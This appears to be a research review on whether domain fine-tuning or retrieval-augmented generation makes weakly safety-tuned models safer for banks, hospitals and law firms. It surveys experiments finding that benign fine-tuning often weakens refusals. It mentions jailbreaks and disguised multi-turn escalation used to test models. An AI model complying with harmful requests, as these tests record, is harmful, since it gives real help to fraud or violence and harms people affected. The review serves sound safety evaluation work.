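# Does domain fine-tuning or retrieval make a weakly safety-tuned language model safer for regulated use?

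## The question and how the two techniques work

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Hospitals, law firms and banks rarely build their own model. Instead, they adapt an existing one to their field, mainly in two ways. Domain fine-tuning trains the model further on examples from the field. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the organization's own documents and gives the model relevant passages with each question. Many of these organizations expect the adapted model to be safer as well as better informed, which matters most when the original model had little safety training.

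The Dutch bank ABN AMRO used both techniques. Its Customer Data Solutions department looks after customers' identity data, and the bank's rules normally forbid sending such data to an outside AI service. Girotti (2026), in *Secure Domain Adaptation of Mistral-7B for Banking*, describes an assistant that runs entirely on the bank's own infrastructure. It uses Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) and run or alter the model. Girotti trained it on roughly 1,600 questions and answers about the department's teams, projects and policies, and connected it to some 3,500 pages of internal documents.

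Mistral-7B, released by the French company Mistral AI in 2023, exists in several versions. *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* states that the model "does not have any moderation mechanisms", and the *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1* card has the same notice for the first chat version. According to 404 Media's *260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder*, the company added these notices only after the release, when examples of the model's output were already circulating on Twitter. A bank or clinic that starts from either version gets a model with almost no trained refusals.

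Other institutions have made similar choices, though not always with weakly protected models. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs the open-weight model Qwen3-235B with retrieval inside its own network, where 1,028 people used it over five months. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) documents a trial programme in which ten banks tried fine-tuning, retrieval and other methods. In projects like these, "secure" often means mainly that confidential data stay inside the institution, which is a real benefit but does not affect what the model writes.

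### How a model acquires its refusals

The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights to better predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. It has also absorbed what the text contained, including a good deal about poisons, fraud and malware.

Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of requests with suitable replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Mistral AI used publicly available conversation datasets for this. Safety tuning teaches the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. A developer may write example refusals for it to imitate, or have people compare pairs of answers and train it to favour the preferred ones. Developers often mix instruction and safety tuning, and they can release a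 model at any point in the process. A chat model that answers politely and fluently may therefore have had no safety tuning.

The *starting model* is the model before the deployer adapts it. It is *weakly safety-tuned* if it complies with a large share of plainly harmful requests even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse). There is no agreed cut-off, but the extremes are easy to tell apart. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) tested several small models, before adapting them, on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Google's Gemma-2 2B refused 197 of the requests, while TinyLlama 1B refused none.

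### Domain fine-tuning

The policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2024) describes fine-tuning as further training on a smaller, tailored dataset. The deployer first collects example prompts, *x*, each with a desired answer, *y*. One of Girotti's examples pairs a question about the department's key task with a short answer about managing customer identity data. Paramkusham used medical exam questions, legal holdings and contract clauses, and financial questions and answers.

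For each example the training program computes a loss, a number that is small when the model already finds the desired answer likely. For an answer of *T* tokens the usual loss is

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 contributes about 2.3. The program then works out in which direction each trainable weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves it a small step that way:

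new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

Training repeats this for each batch. With 1,600 examples in batches of four, one pass takes 400 updates, and Girotti ran 30 passes. The loss covers only the answers in the dataset, so if those answers contain no refusals, it doesn't directly reward the model for continuing to refuse requests it refused before.

Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many organisations use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

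*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × *BA*

Here *r* is the shared inner dimension of the two thin matrices and *α* is a scaling constant. Girotti set *r* to 8 and *α* to 16. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, and its add-on at *r* = 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The deployer can detach the add-on to get the starting model back, which banks like for audit reasons. While the add-on is attached, the model computes with *W*′, so LoRA changes the effective weights just as full fine-tuning does, and training few parameters does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

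### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval changes the prompt without changing the model's weights. Before anyone asks a question, the deployer cuts the document collection into short passages. Girotti used overlapping windows of about 500 characters, which gave some 18,000 passages. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority instead recommends cutting along logical boundaries, such as splitting a loan agreement into its termination clause, interest-rate clause and so on. A separate embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

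When a user sends a query, the same embedding model converts the query, and the search program finds the passages whose numbers lie closest. ABN AMRO's system takes the top three. Software places them in a fixed template, between an instruction to answer "using only the provided context" and the user's question, and the language model writes its answer from the whole. Other systems search by keywords. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. They write the two set-ups as

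without retrieval: *r* = *G*(*i*′ ⊕ *q*)

with retrieval: *r* = *G*(*i* ⊕ *D* ⊕ *q*)

where *q* is the query, *D* the retrieved documents, *i* and *i*′ the instructions, *r* the response, and ⊕ stands for joining the pieces into one prompt. The model *G* is the same in both lines.

Two details of this procedure matter for safety. First, the instruction to use only the documents is just text in the prompt, and the model's weights still contain everything it learned in pretraining. Second, a search for the three nearest passages returns three passages for every query, including queries the collection cannot answer, unless the deployer adds a minimum score. A system can use both techniques by having a fine-tuned model read the retrieved passages. It can also have filters that check prompts or answers, but those are separate components, and any protection they give does not come from fine-tuning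 or retrieval.

### Why people expect a safety gain

Fine-tuning on domain data could plausibly make a model safer. A model trained on thousands of sober answers about deposits or drug interactions should learn to write that way, and a narrower range of behaviour should give it fewer ways to go wrong. One Hong Kong bank trained its model on examples headed by an instruction to be accurate, concise and neutral and not to "speculate or offer financial advice". Another fine-tuned a model on 1,000 annotated narratives so that its drafts of suspicious-transaction reports would read like those of the bank's own experts. Fine-tuning can change tone and format, which a prompt alone often fails to do reliably, and both matter in a regulated business.

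The argument for retrieval is that it grounds the model's answers in documents the deployer chooses. The deployer can correct those documents without retraining the model, and can have each answer cite the paragraph it came from so that staff or customers can check it. The model can also be instructed to say when the documents don't contain the answer. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority reproduces one prompt that restricts a support bot to the bank's product information and, if the answer is missing, tells it to apologise that it "cannot find that information" and give a telephone number. An and colleagues explain how this reasoning extends to safety: if retrieved documents shape the response, keeping harmful statements out of the documents might be expected to keep them out of the response.

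Most of these reasons concern accuracy. They apply to harmful requests only if a model trained or instructed to stick to its subject treats those requests as off-topic. A mortgage assistant may treat a request for help building a bomb that way. It is much less clear that it would do the same with a question about hiding income from a lender, since that question is about mortgages.

### Two harms, and how to count them

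*Harmful compliance* means the model helps with a request it should have refused. *Wrong advice* means the model gives a false, incomplete or unsuitable answer to a legitimate question.

| Field | Harmful compliance | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Explaining how to forge a prescription for opioids | Telling a patient that two drugs are safe together when they interact dangerously |
| Law | Drafting a message to frighten a witness out of testifying | Citing a court decision that does not exist |
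| Finance | Showing how to split cash deposits to avoid a money-laundering report | Telling a saver that a deposit has no early-withdrawal penalty when it costs 60 days' interest |

The two harms can move in opposite directions. A model that learns more pharmacology may give better answers both to patients and to someone planning a poisoning. Accuracy makes an answer to a harmful request more dangerous, and refusing a legitimate question is often a failure too, so each harm needs its own evaluation. Girotti scored the bank's assistant from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and clarity on 100 questions, and a colleague from the department checked the scores. This is a sensible way to look for wrong advice, but a high score would not show whether the assistant would help a fraudster.

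Some test sets don't clearly separate harmful requests from legitimate professional questions. The 16 risk categories that An and colleagues use include unauthorised practice of law, tailored financial advice and unauthorised medical advice, alongside malware and violence. An answer in one of those professional categories may count as unsafe even if the person had a good reason to ask. An and colleagues note that answering legal questions may not be a violation when the document collection consists of statutes.

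Researchers measure harmful compliance with three different rates. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 plainly harmful requests and it refuses 70. Of the other 30 answers, 12 are vague or irrelevant and 18 give real help.

- The *non-refusal rate* is the share of answers in which the tester detects no refusal, here 30%.
- The *unsafe-response rate* is the share of answers that a judge labels harmful, here 18%.
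- The *attack success rate* is the share of jailbreak attempts that work. If the tester rewrites the 70 refused requests as jailbreaks and 14 of them now get harmful answers, it is 20%.

Researchers do not always use these terms consistently. Paramkusham searches the first 600 characters of each answer for 24 phrases such as "I cannot" and reports the share of answers with no match as an attack success rate, although the requests contain no jailbreak. By the definitions above, this is a non-refusal rate. It can overstate harm, particularly for a very small model that refuses nothing but may also be too weak to give useful instructions. The search can also miss refusals that are worded unusually. To measure unsafe responses, most researchers use a safety judge, a model that labels answers as safe or unsafe. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 and found that it agreed with a second judge 85%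 of the time, so a difference of a point or two between systems may not be meaningful.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Controlled experiments come closest to answering the question. A researcher tests a model, fine-tunes it or adds retrieval, and tests it again with the same requests, so few other things could explain a change in the model's safety. But these experiments often use small models and public datasets, and a deployer's data may differ. Other studies compare published medical, legal or financial models with the models they were built from. People use these products in practice, but their makers typically changed several things at once, which makes the cause of any difference harder to isolate.

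Theory and measurements of a model's internal workings can suggest why training on harmless data might weaken refusals, and therefore when to expect it, but not how large the effect would be in a particular bank or clinic. Tests of professional advice measure the other harm, bad advice, and a good result on them does not show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Experiments with flawed or poisoned data cover cases where the deployer's material is not clean. Trials of remedies show whether a deployer can add or restore safe behaviour and how much usefulness is lost in doing so. Regulators' documents contain no such measurements, but they set out what a deployer must be able to show.

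## Controlled experiments: the same model before and after domain fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They took two chat models with strong safety tuning, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and trained each for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, neither designed to do harm. Before and after training, they gave each model the same 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. The system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) also stayed the same. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, a strict version of the unsafe-response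 rate.

| Starting model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning Llama-2 on Alpaca, with the batch size and learning rate that Meta's guide recommends, raised its fully harmful answers from one to about 53 out of 330. Safety was consistently weaker in some categories, including malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, two of which would worry a bank most.

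Later work mostly confirmed the direction of the effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports more harmful compliance in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on maths problems, sentiment labels and code. The size of the effect is much less settled, and some models became safer in later experiments. Alpaca and Dolly are general-purpose datasets, so the 2023 results don't show how a hospital's or law firm's own kind of data would affect a model.

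### Medical, legal and financial data

Paramkusham tested that directly on small models. The full design has 216 runs, covering every combination of three models, three fields, two versions of the training data, four training methods and three random seeds (a seed fixes the order of the examples and other random elements of training). Fifty-four runs use ordinary fine-tuning. The other 162 use one of three methods meant to preserve safety: replaying safety data, preference training or merging in a safety add-on.

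The medical training set has 9,502 examples, a mixture of US licensing-exam questions and yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. The legal and financial sets have 15,000 each. In the legal examples, the model must pick the correct holding of a case or find a clause in a contract. The financial examples include open questions with answers and sentences to classify by sentiment. Paramkusham trained a LoRA add-on on each set for three epochs and kept the saved version with the lowest loss on held-out examples from the same field, then gave each model the 200 HarmBench requests again.

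These are the averages over three seeds for the two safety-tuned models, using the unaltered training data:

| Model | Non-refusal rate | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, before | 0.015 | 0.531 |
| after medical data | 0.118 | 0.462 |
| after legal data | 0.022 | 0.523 |
| after financial data | 0.043 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, before | 0.085 | 0.434 |
| after medical data | 0.133 | 0.408 |
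| after legal data | 0.102 | 0.456 |
| after financial data | 0.112 | 0.456 |

In the second version of the data, Paramkusham altered about 60% of the examples with misleading statements, contradictions or shuffled answers. This changed the non-refusal rate by at most 0.05 compared with the unaltered data, in no consistent direction. Across both versions, non-refusal rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, field and data. The average rise was 0.033, or six to seven more of the 200 requests. The largest was 0.103, for Gemma-2 on medical data, where unrefused requests rose from 3 to about 24, although the model still refused 88% of the 200 requests. TinyLlama 1B, the third model, refused none of the requests before fine-tuning, so its non-refusal rate could not rise.

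I would not read much into the smallest changes.

Results for a single combination had standard deviations of up to 0.043 across three seeds, and Paramkusham ran no significance tests, so the shifts after legal training could easily be chance. Legal documents are also long, and training cut every example off at 512 tokens, which may have removed some of the legal answers. That loss would be enough to explain why legal data changed so little.

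TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common false beliefs. Its score is the share of probability a model gives to the true answers out of all the true and false options. It is a rough check on general truthfulness and does not measure harmful compliance or the quality of professional advice. Gemma-2 lost 10–13% of its score after medical and financial training. Llama 3.2 lost a little after medical training but gained about 0.02 after legal and financial training. The same legal and financial training slightly raised its non-refusal rate in those fields, so a deployer who checked only TruthfulQA would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in non-refusals.

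### The apostrophe that looked like a safety collapse

The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that training on legal text raised Llama 3.2's non-refusal rate from 0.130 to 0.702. The correct figures showed a much smaller rise, from 0.085 to 0.102.

The scoring program's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, but Llama often wrote phrases such as "I can't" with a curly one. The program treated the two as different characters, so it missed these refusals and counted them as compliance. Paramkusham fixed the program by converting curly apostrophes to straight ones, then scored the saved answers again. For the three legal runs, the measured compliance rates fell from 0.840, 0.490 and 0.775 to 0.105, 0.120 and 0.080. On average, about 120 of the 200 answers per run changed category.

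The same program scored the model before and after training, but its errors didn't cancel out because training changed how often the model used curly apostrophes. The program missed about 9 refusals by the starting model and about 120 by the legal model. Reading a few dozen answers would have exposed the problem. The revised paper of September 2026 reports the corrected rates but still includes a leftover copy of the old conclusion, with the rise from 0.13 to 0.70, so the wrong figure may keep circulating.

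### Why other studies find larger effects

An average rise of 3 percentage points is small next to the 11 to 26 points that Qi and colleagues measured. Paramkusham's models are much smaller than Llama-2-7b-Chat, but size is a poor explanation for the difference. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues trained six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 everyday instructions and answers. They checked by hand that none of the examples touched on safety. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests with a judge that decides whether an answer substantially helps. The compliance rate is the share of answers that do.

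After one epoch of English data, Gemma-3-1B's compliance rate rose from 30.2% to 65.5%. Llama-3.2-1B, which is about the same size and had identical training, rose only from 34.5% to 38.4%. The 3–4 billion parameter models generally changed less than the smaller ones. Small models can therefore lose a lot of safety, but how much depends heavily on the model family. Llama 3.2 1B is also one of the two safety-tuned models in Paramkusham's study, where it rose by 2 to 5 points on unaltered data. This model therefore changed little in both studies, even though they used different data and scoring.

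Learning rate clearly matters within a given experiment. When Qi and colleagues raised it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and used smaller batches, Llama-2 generally became more harmful. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used harmless examples selected for their tendency to weaken refusals, and found that harmfulness climbed to a plateau at rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 2 × 10⁻⁴ for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks, one of them medical exam questions. The higher rate damaged safety substantially more in all three models on most tasks, and the model with the weakest starting safety became less safe even at the lower rate. The higher rate also usually gave better task accuracy, so a deployer who tunes for accuracy alone will tend to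 pick the more damaging setting.

But Paramkusham did not train gently. Hawkins and colleagues estimate an effective learning rate for LoRA by multiplying the learning rate by the scaling factor *α*/*r*:

Hawkins and colleagues: 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 8 = 4 × 10⁻⁴

Paramkusham: 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 2 = 4 × 10⁻⁴

The result is the same in both studies, but Gemma-3-1B changed drastically in one and Gemma-2 2B only modestly in the other. When Hawkins and colleagues cut the scaling factor from 8 to 2, Gemma-3-1B still rose to 44.1%. One remaining difference is that Paramkusham's add-on altered only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to each other, whereas Zhang and colleagues adapted all the linear layers. Nobody has tested whether this explains the gap.

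The format of the data is a better candidate explanation. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, distinguish open-ended instructions, such as those in Alpaca, from tasks with a fixed correct answer, such as true/false or multiple-choice questions. They trained Llama-2 7B on seven datasets of fixed-answer tasks in their usual format and concluded that a well-meaning user was unlikely to end up with a harmful model this way. They made the same data dangerous by rewriting each item as a command with a full-sentence reply and adding a prompt describing the model as absolutely obedient. Most of Paramkusham's examples have a letter, a label or an extract as the answer, which fits the modest result.

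Zhang and colleagues dispute the reassuring part of that conclusion, arguing that Eiras and colleagues used a model with strong initial safety and cautious learning rates. At the higher learning rate, Llama-3 8B gave unsafe answers to 31% of harmful requests after training on school maths problems and 15% after medical exam questions, averaged over three test sets. They call this an attack success rate, but the requests contain no jailbreak. Paramkusham's results don't neatly match the answer format either, since Gemma-2 lost more refusals after training on medical exam questions than on the financial data, part of which is open-ended. Fixed answers probably reduce the risk without removing it. This is little help to many deployers, whose data look more like Dolly. For example, ABN AMRO's 1,600 questions about its own department have answers written in sentences.

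Paramkusham also trained the models on examples in an Alpaca-style template but tested them with harmful requests in each model's normal chat format. If some of what a model learns depends on the prompt layout, this mismatch would hide part of the change. Qi and colleagues used the same conversation format and system prompt throughout, as a deployed assistant normally would. Paramkusham did not test the effect of the mismatch, so the modest figures could understate the change in a real deployment.

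The choice of test requests also makes a large difference. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 8.5% of the HarmBench requests in Paramkusham's test and complied with 34.5% of the SORRY-Bench requests in Hawkins and colleagues' test. SORRY-Bench includes milder material, such as political persuasion and unqualified advice. When a model is close to the line between refusing and complying on many requests, a small change to it can probably reverse more of its refusals.

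### When a one-letter answer counts as harmful

A deployer doesn't fine-tune at random settings. It tries several and keeps the version that does the job best. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that safety experiments should do the same, since otherwise a researcher may be measuring a model nobody would use. They trained four models on five datasets, with four LoRA settings and five epochs each. For the four datasets with checkable answers, they picked the most accurate checkpoint and compared it with the starting model on 1,840 unsafe questions. Llama Guard 3, a safety judge from Meta, produced these unsafe-response rates:

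| Starting model | Before | After maths | After science | After multiple choice | After true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Most changes in safety were small in the two Llama models, while Qwen-3-4B became considerably safer on three of the four tasks. Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. Several other experiments stopped after one epoch, so they may have tested their models when they were most harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers.

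The two high figures, 48.7% and 35.8%, come from models trained to answer science questions with a single letter. The researchers read the answers and found that these models often responded to harmful questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. In one case from the true/false task, a user asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, the model answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked the answer unsafe. The model had become useless for conversation, but its answer gave no help with covering up a crime. The researchers recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity rises when a language model assigns a text a low probability, so it can flag broken answers.

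The same problem may affect the other studies. Zhang and colleagues also used Llama Guard 3, and three of their seven tasks are multiple-choice, so some of the answers it rated unsafe may be stray letters. Stray letters can't explain all their results, because their maths examples have worked solutions in sentences and did more damage to Llama-3's safety than the medical exam questions. A keyword search for refusals has the same weakness, because it counts the answer "C" as a non-refusal. Paramkusham's largest rise in non-refusals followed training on medical data full of multiple-choice questions, so some of the additional ones may be letters rather than help with a crime.

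Changing the test questions or the judge can reverse the conclusion. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than its starting model on the SORRY-Bench questions but less safe on 500 plainly malicious prompts. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rate of harmful answers measured by Llama Guard sometimes fell while the compliance rate measured by the SORRY-Bench judge rose.

### The same recipe, run again

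In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how much a safety score varies when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, repeated each run with five seeds, and saved the model after each of five epochs. They tested 150 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, including those from an additional experiment described below.

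Compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but the amount varied. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama models that were trained identically except for the seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Scores also varied when the researchers tested a single model five times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. The spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for their starting models. A higher temperature raised Llama's average compliance but made no visible difference to Mistral's. Because two seeds can differ by nine points, a single run before and after training can't reliably detect an effect of the size Paramkusham reports.

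The additional experiment tested whether the damage comes from the content of the data or from the training process itself. Fraser and colleagues kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions, replaced the answers with ones Llama had written, and trained Llama on them. Compliance ended up only slightly above the starting level and far below the level after training on the original answers. So the compression, the LoRA add-on and the repeated updates do little harm on their own, and most of the harm comes from the new content or style of the answers.

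The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the plain pretrained versions. If the researchers used those, part of the rise could come from the models learning to answer questions rather than losing their tendency to refuse. That would also fit the experiment with self-written answers, since a pretrained model's own answers would teach it nothing new about answering. The evidence on variation between runs holds either way.

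Fraser and colleagues also show that a model can comply with a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. When asked for insults to use on a relative, a fine-tuned Llama made a vague remark about the economy, while a fine-tuned Mistral listed actual insults. The judge counted both answers as compliance, so they raised the compliance rate equally.

### Training in one language, testing in another

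Many hospitals and banks work in a language other than English, but most of the experiments so far used only English. Hawkins and colleagues translated their 1,000 training examples into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They also translated the SORRY-Bench requests, and native speakers corrected the translations. They evaluated 357 models across all the languages, seeds and settings.

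Training on the same harmless content had different effects depending on its language. For Gemma-3-1B, compliance with English requests reached 65.5% after training in English, 72.0% after Portuguese and 76.8% after Hindi. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 38.4%, 49.5% and 50.5%. Llama's apparent resistance in English was therefore partly a result of training it in English.

The results for Gemma-3-4B are more worrying for deployers. Training in English hardly changed how often it complied with English requests, and training in other languages generally reduced that rate. But the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as the starting model, an increase that a Portuguese bank relying on the standard English test would have missed. Other combinations of model and training language showed the opposite pattern. After training in Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B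 complied with fewer Hindi requests (13.7%, down from 23.0%) but more English ones.

Lower compliance with harmful requests can reflect a deteriorating model rather than a safer one. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance fell from 83.2% to 69.8% after English training, but it also followed harmless instructions less often, which suggests that the model was deteriorating. After five epochs, compliance often fell to zero across the models, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to collapsing ability. Translation quality was also a weakness, particularly for Irish, where reviewers judged 17% of a sample of training examples inaccurate. General ability, as measured by a short knowledge test, did not reliably predict safety, since scores rose with compliance in some models and fell as it rose in others.

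### From a tested model to a working product

These experiments show that training caused a change if the change is larger than the variation between seeds and remains after the scoring is checked. They measure the combined effect of everything in the training, including the data, prompt format and learning rate. Separating these effects requires further controls, such as the self-written answers that Fraser and colleagues used.

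However, researchers usually test a bare model with one blunt request at a time. A working assistant has a system prompt, often a document search and filters, and users who can rephrase a question after a refusal. Testing only direct requests can also miss a weakness entirely. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* that a medical version of Llama-2-Chat complied with 0% of direct requests but 31% under an automated jailbreak.

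Safeguards around a model can also make fine-tuning look safer than it would by itself. Fraser and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the model became safer on average. They saw in OpenAI's log that the company had checked the new model against its usage policies before enabling it, and they suspect it added other safeguards they could not see. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the training and OpenAI's precautions. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own servers won't have those precautions unless it builds them itself.

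## Published medical, legal and financial models compared with the models they came from

Many organisations download a medical or legal model that someone else has already fine-tuned, and they inherit whatever effect that training had on the model's refusals. Researchers test for this effect by giving the same harmful requests to published specialised models and to the general-purpose models they came from.

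However, the researcher no longer controls what changed. Along with adding medical content, the model's maker may have altered the chat format, mixed in general instructions or added safety examples. The result can still help a hospital choose between two finished models, but it is less useful for deciding whether to train a model on the hospital's own records.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind, with 100 models. Some are widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, and others are open models that the researchers adapted under controlled conditions, so they know exactly what changed. The researchers ran general safety tests and tests specific to the field on these models and the models they came from.

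Harmless fine-tuning often changed measured safety a great deal, but in no consistent direction. Models frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others. A law firm that ran only one test could therefore honestly report that its model had become safer when a second test would have shown the opposite. The maths-trained Llama model of Vishnubhotla and colleagues showed the same mixed results on a small scale.

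These results suggest that specialisation does not reliably make a model safer, but does not always make it less safe either. Safety assessments usually cover only the starting model, on the assumption that its behaviour survives later training. Khan and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model has to be tested again, in the setting where people will use it.

### II-Medical and its Qwen3 parents

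The clearest comparison of a published model with its direct parent comes from a Japanese benchmark, *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models keep to medical ethics when a user pushes them over several turns of conversation. Its questions are based on 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, on subjects such as informed consent and conflicts of interest. Five language models each wrote ten harmful questions in Japanese for every guideline. The researchers kept only the questions that at least two of a separate group of five models refused to answer, which left 1,935.

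An automated search then found seven ways to disguise such questions, for example as historical research or as fiction. Other models used these disguises to write conversations that begin innocently and escalate. The final test has 2,345 three-turn conversations, five for each combination of guideline and disguise. Two judge models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged the scores.

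II-Medical is a pair of medical reasoning models that the developer Intelligent Internet fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3.

| Size | Qwen3 | II-Medical | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

Both medical models did worse than the models they came from. Human annotators scored 327 answers from across the tested models, and the judges' scores differed from theirs by 1.5 points on average, which is more than the gap between the two smaller models. However, each model's average covers about 7,000 answers, so random errors should largely cancel out, though a consistent bias against II-Medical's style of answering would not. Liu and colleagues point out that the larger model lost more, but two pairs from one developer can't establish a trend with size.

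They also claim more broadly that medical models are more vulnerable than general-purpose models of similar size, but the evidence for this is weaker. The other four medical models they tested are two versions each of Google's MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1, and the researchers did not test the models these were built from. Their low scores could come from a weaker starting model rather than from medical training.

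The English results have the same limitation. A model passes a conversation if all three of its answers score above 2. The 32-billion-parameter II-Medical passed 17% of the Japanese conversations and 8% of the English ones, and all six medical models did worse in English than in Japanese. Weak Japanese therefore does not explain the poor results. But the test has no English results for the Qwen3 models, so it can't show how much of the weakness in English came from medical training.

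### Fourteen medical models in charge of a hospital robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) included medical models from more developers. In its simulation, a language model controls a robot in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. The model reads an instruction and either refuses or replies with commands from a list of 11 skills, such as picking up an object or switching a machine on or off. The 270 harmful instructions, none of which uses a jailbreak, include telling the robot to ignore an emergency alarm and to give one patient another patient's medicine.

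A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked each response for violations of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses with at least one violation, which is close to an unsafe-response rate. The method follows MedSafetyBench, a set of harmful medical questions that Han and colleagues published in 2024. MedSafetyBench was an early attempt to test medical models for harmful compliance as well as medical knowledge, but it contains only single questions in English and covers only written answers.

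Nakao and Takemoto paired 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45). Seven of the 14 were safer than their counterparts. The direction depended heavily on which model it was:

| Medical model | Model family | Violation rate compared with counterpart |
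|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Lower |
| Meditron3 | Llama 3.1 | Higher |
| OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 | Higher |
| Aloe | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | Higher |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 | Higher |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 | Lower |

The test measures only whether the models shifted in one direction overall, so the high p-value does not mean that medical training had little effect. The result would be similar if half of the models had become much safer and half much less safe. Several of the models also share a developer, so the 14 pairs are not independent. Because the UltraMedical models all moved one way and the Aloe models all moved the other, the developer's training recipe probably matters more than the medical subject matter.

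Nakao and Takemoto take UltraMedical as a sign that medical training can preserve safety if developers design it to. That is plausible, but they did not investigate what UltraMedical's developers did differently.

Many of the open-weight models also had little safety to lose. Every Llama model in the study carried out more than 60% of the harmful instructions, and the family averaged 81%. On this test they would all count as weakly safety-tuned. The median violation rate was 73% for open-weight models and 24% for proprietary ones, and among open-weight models the newer and larger ones did better. For a hospital, the choice of starting model may therefore matter more than whether it has had medical training. But privacy rules often lead hospitals to use models they can run themselves, which are mostly the less safe ones.

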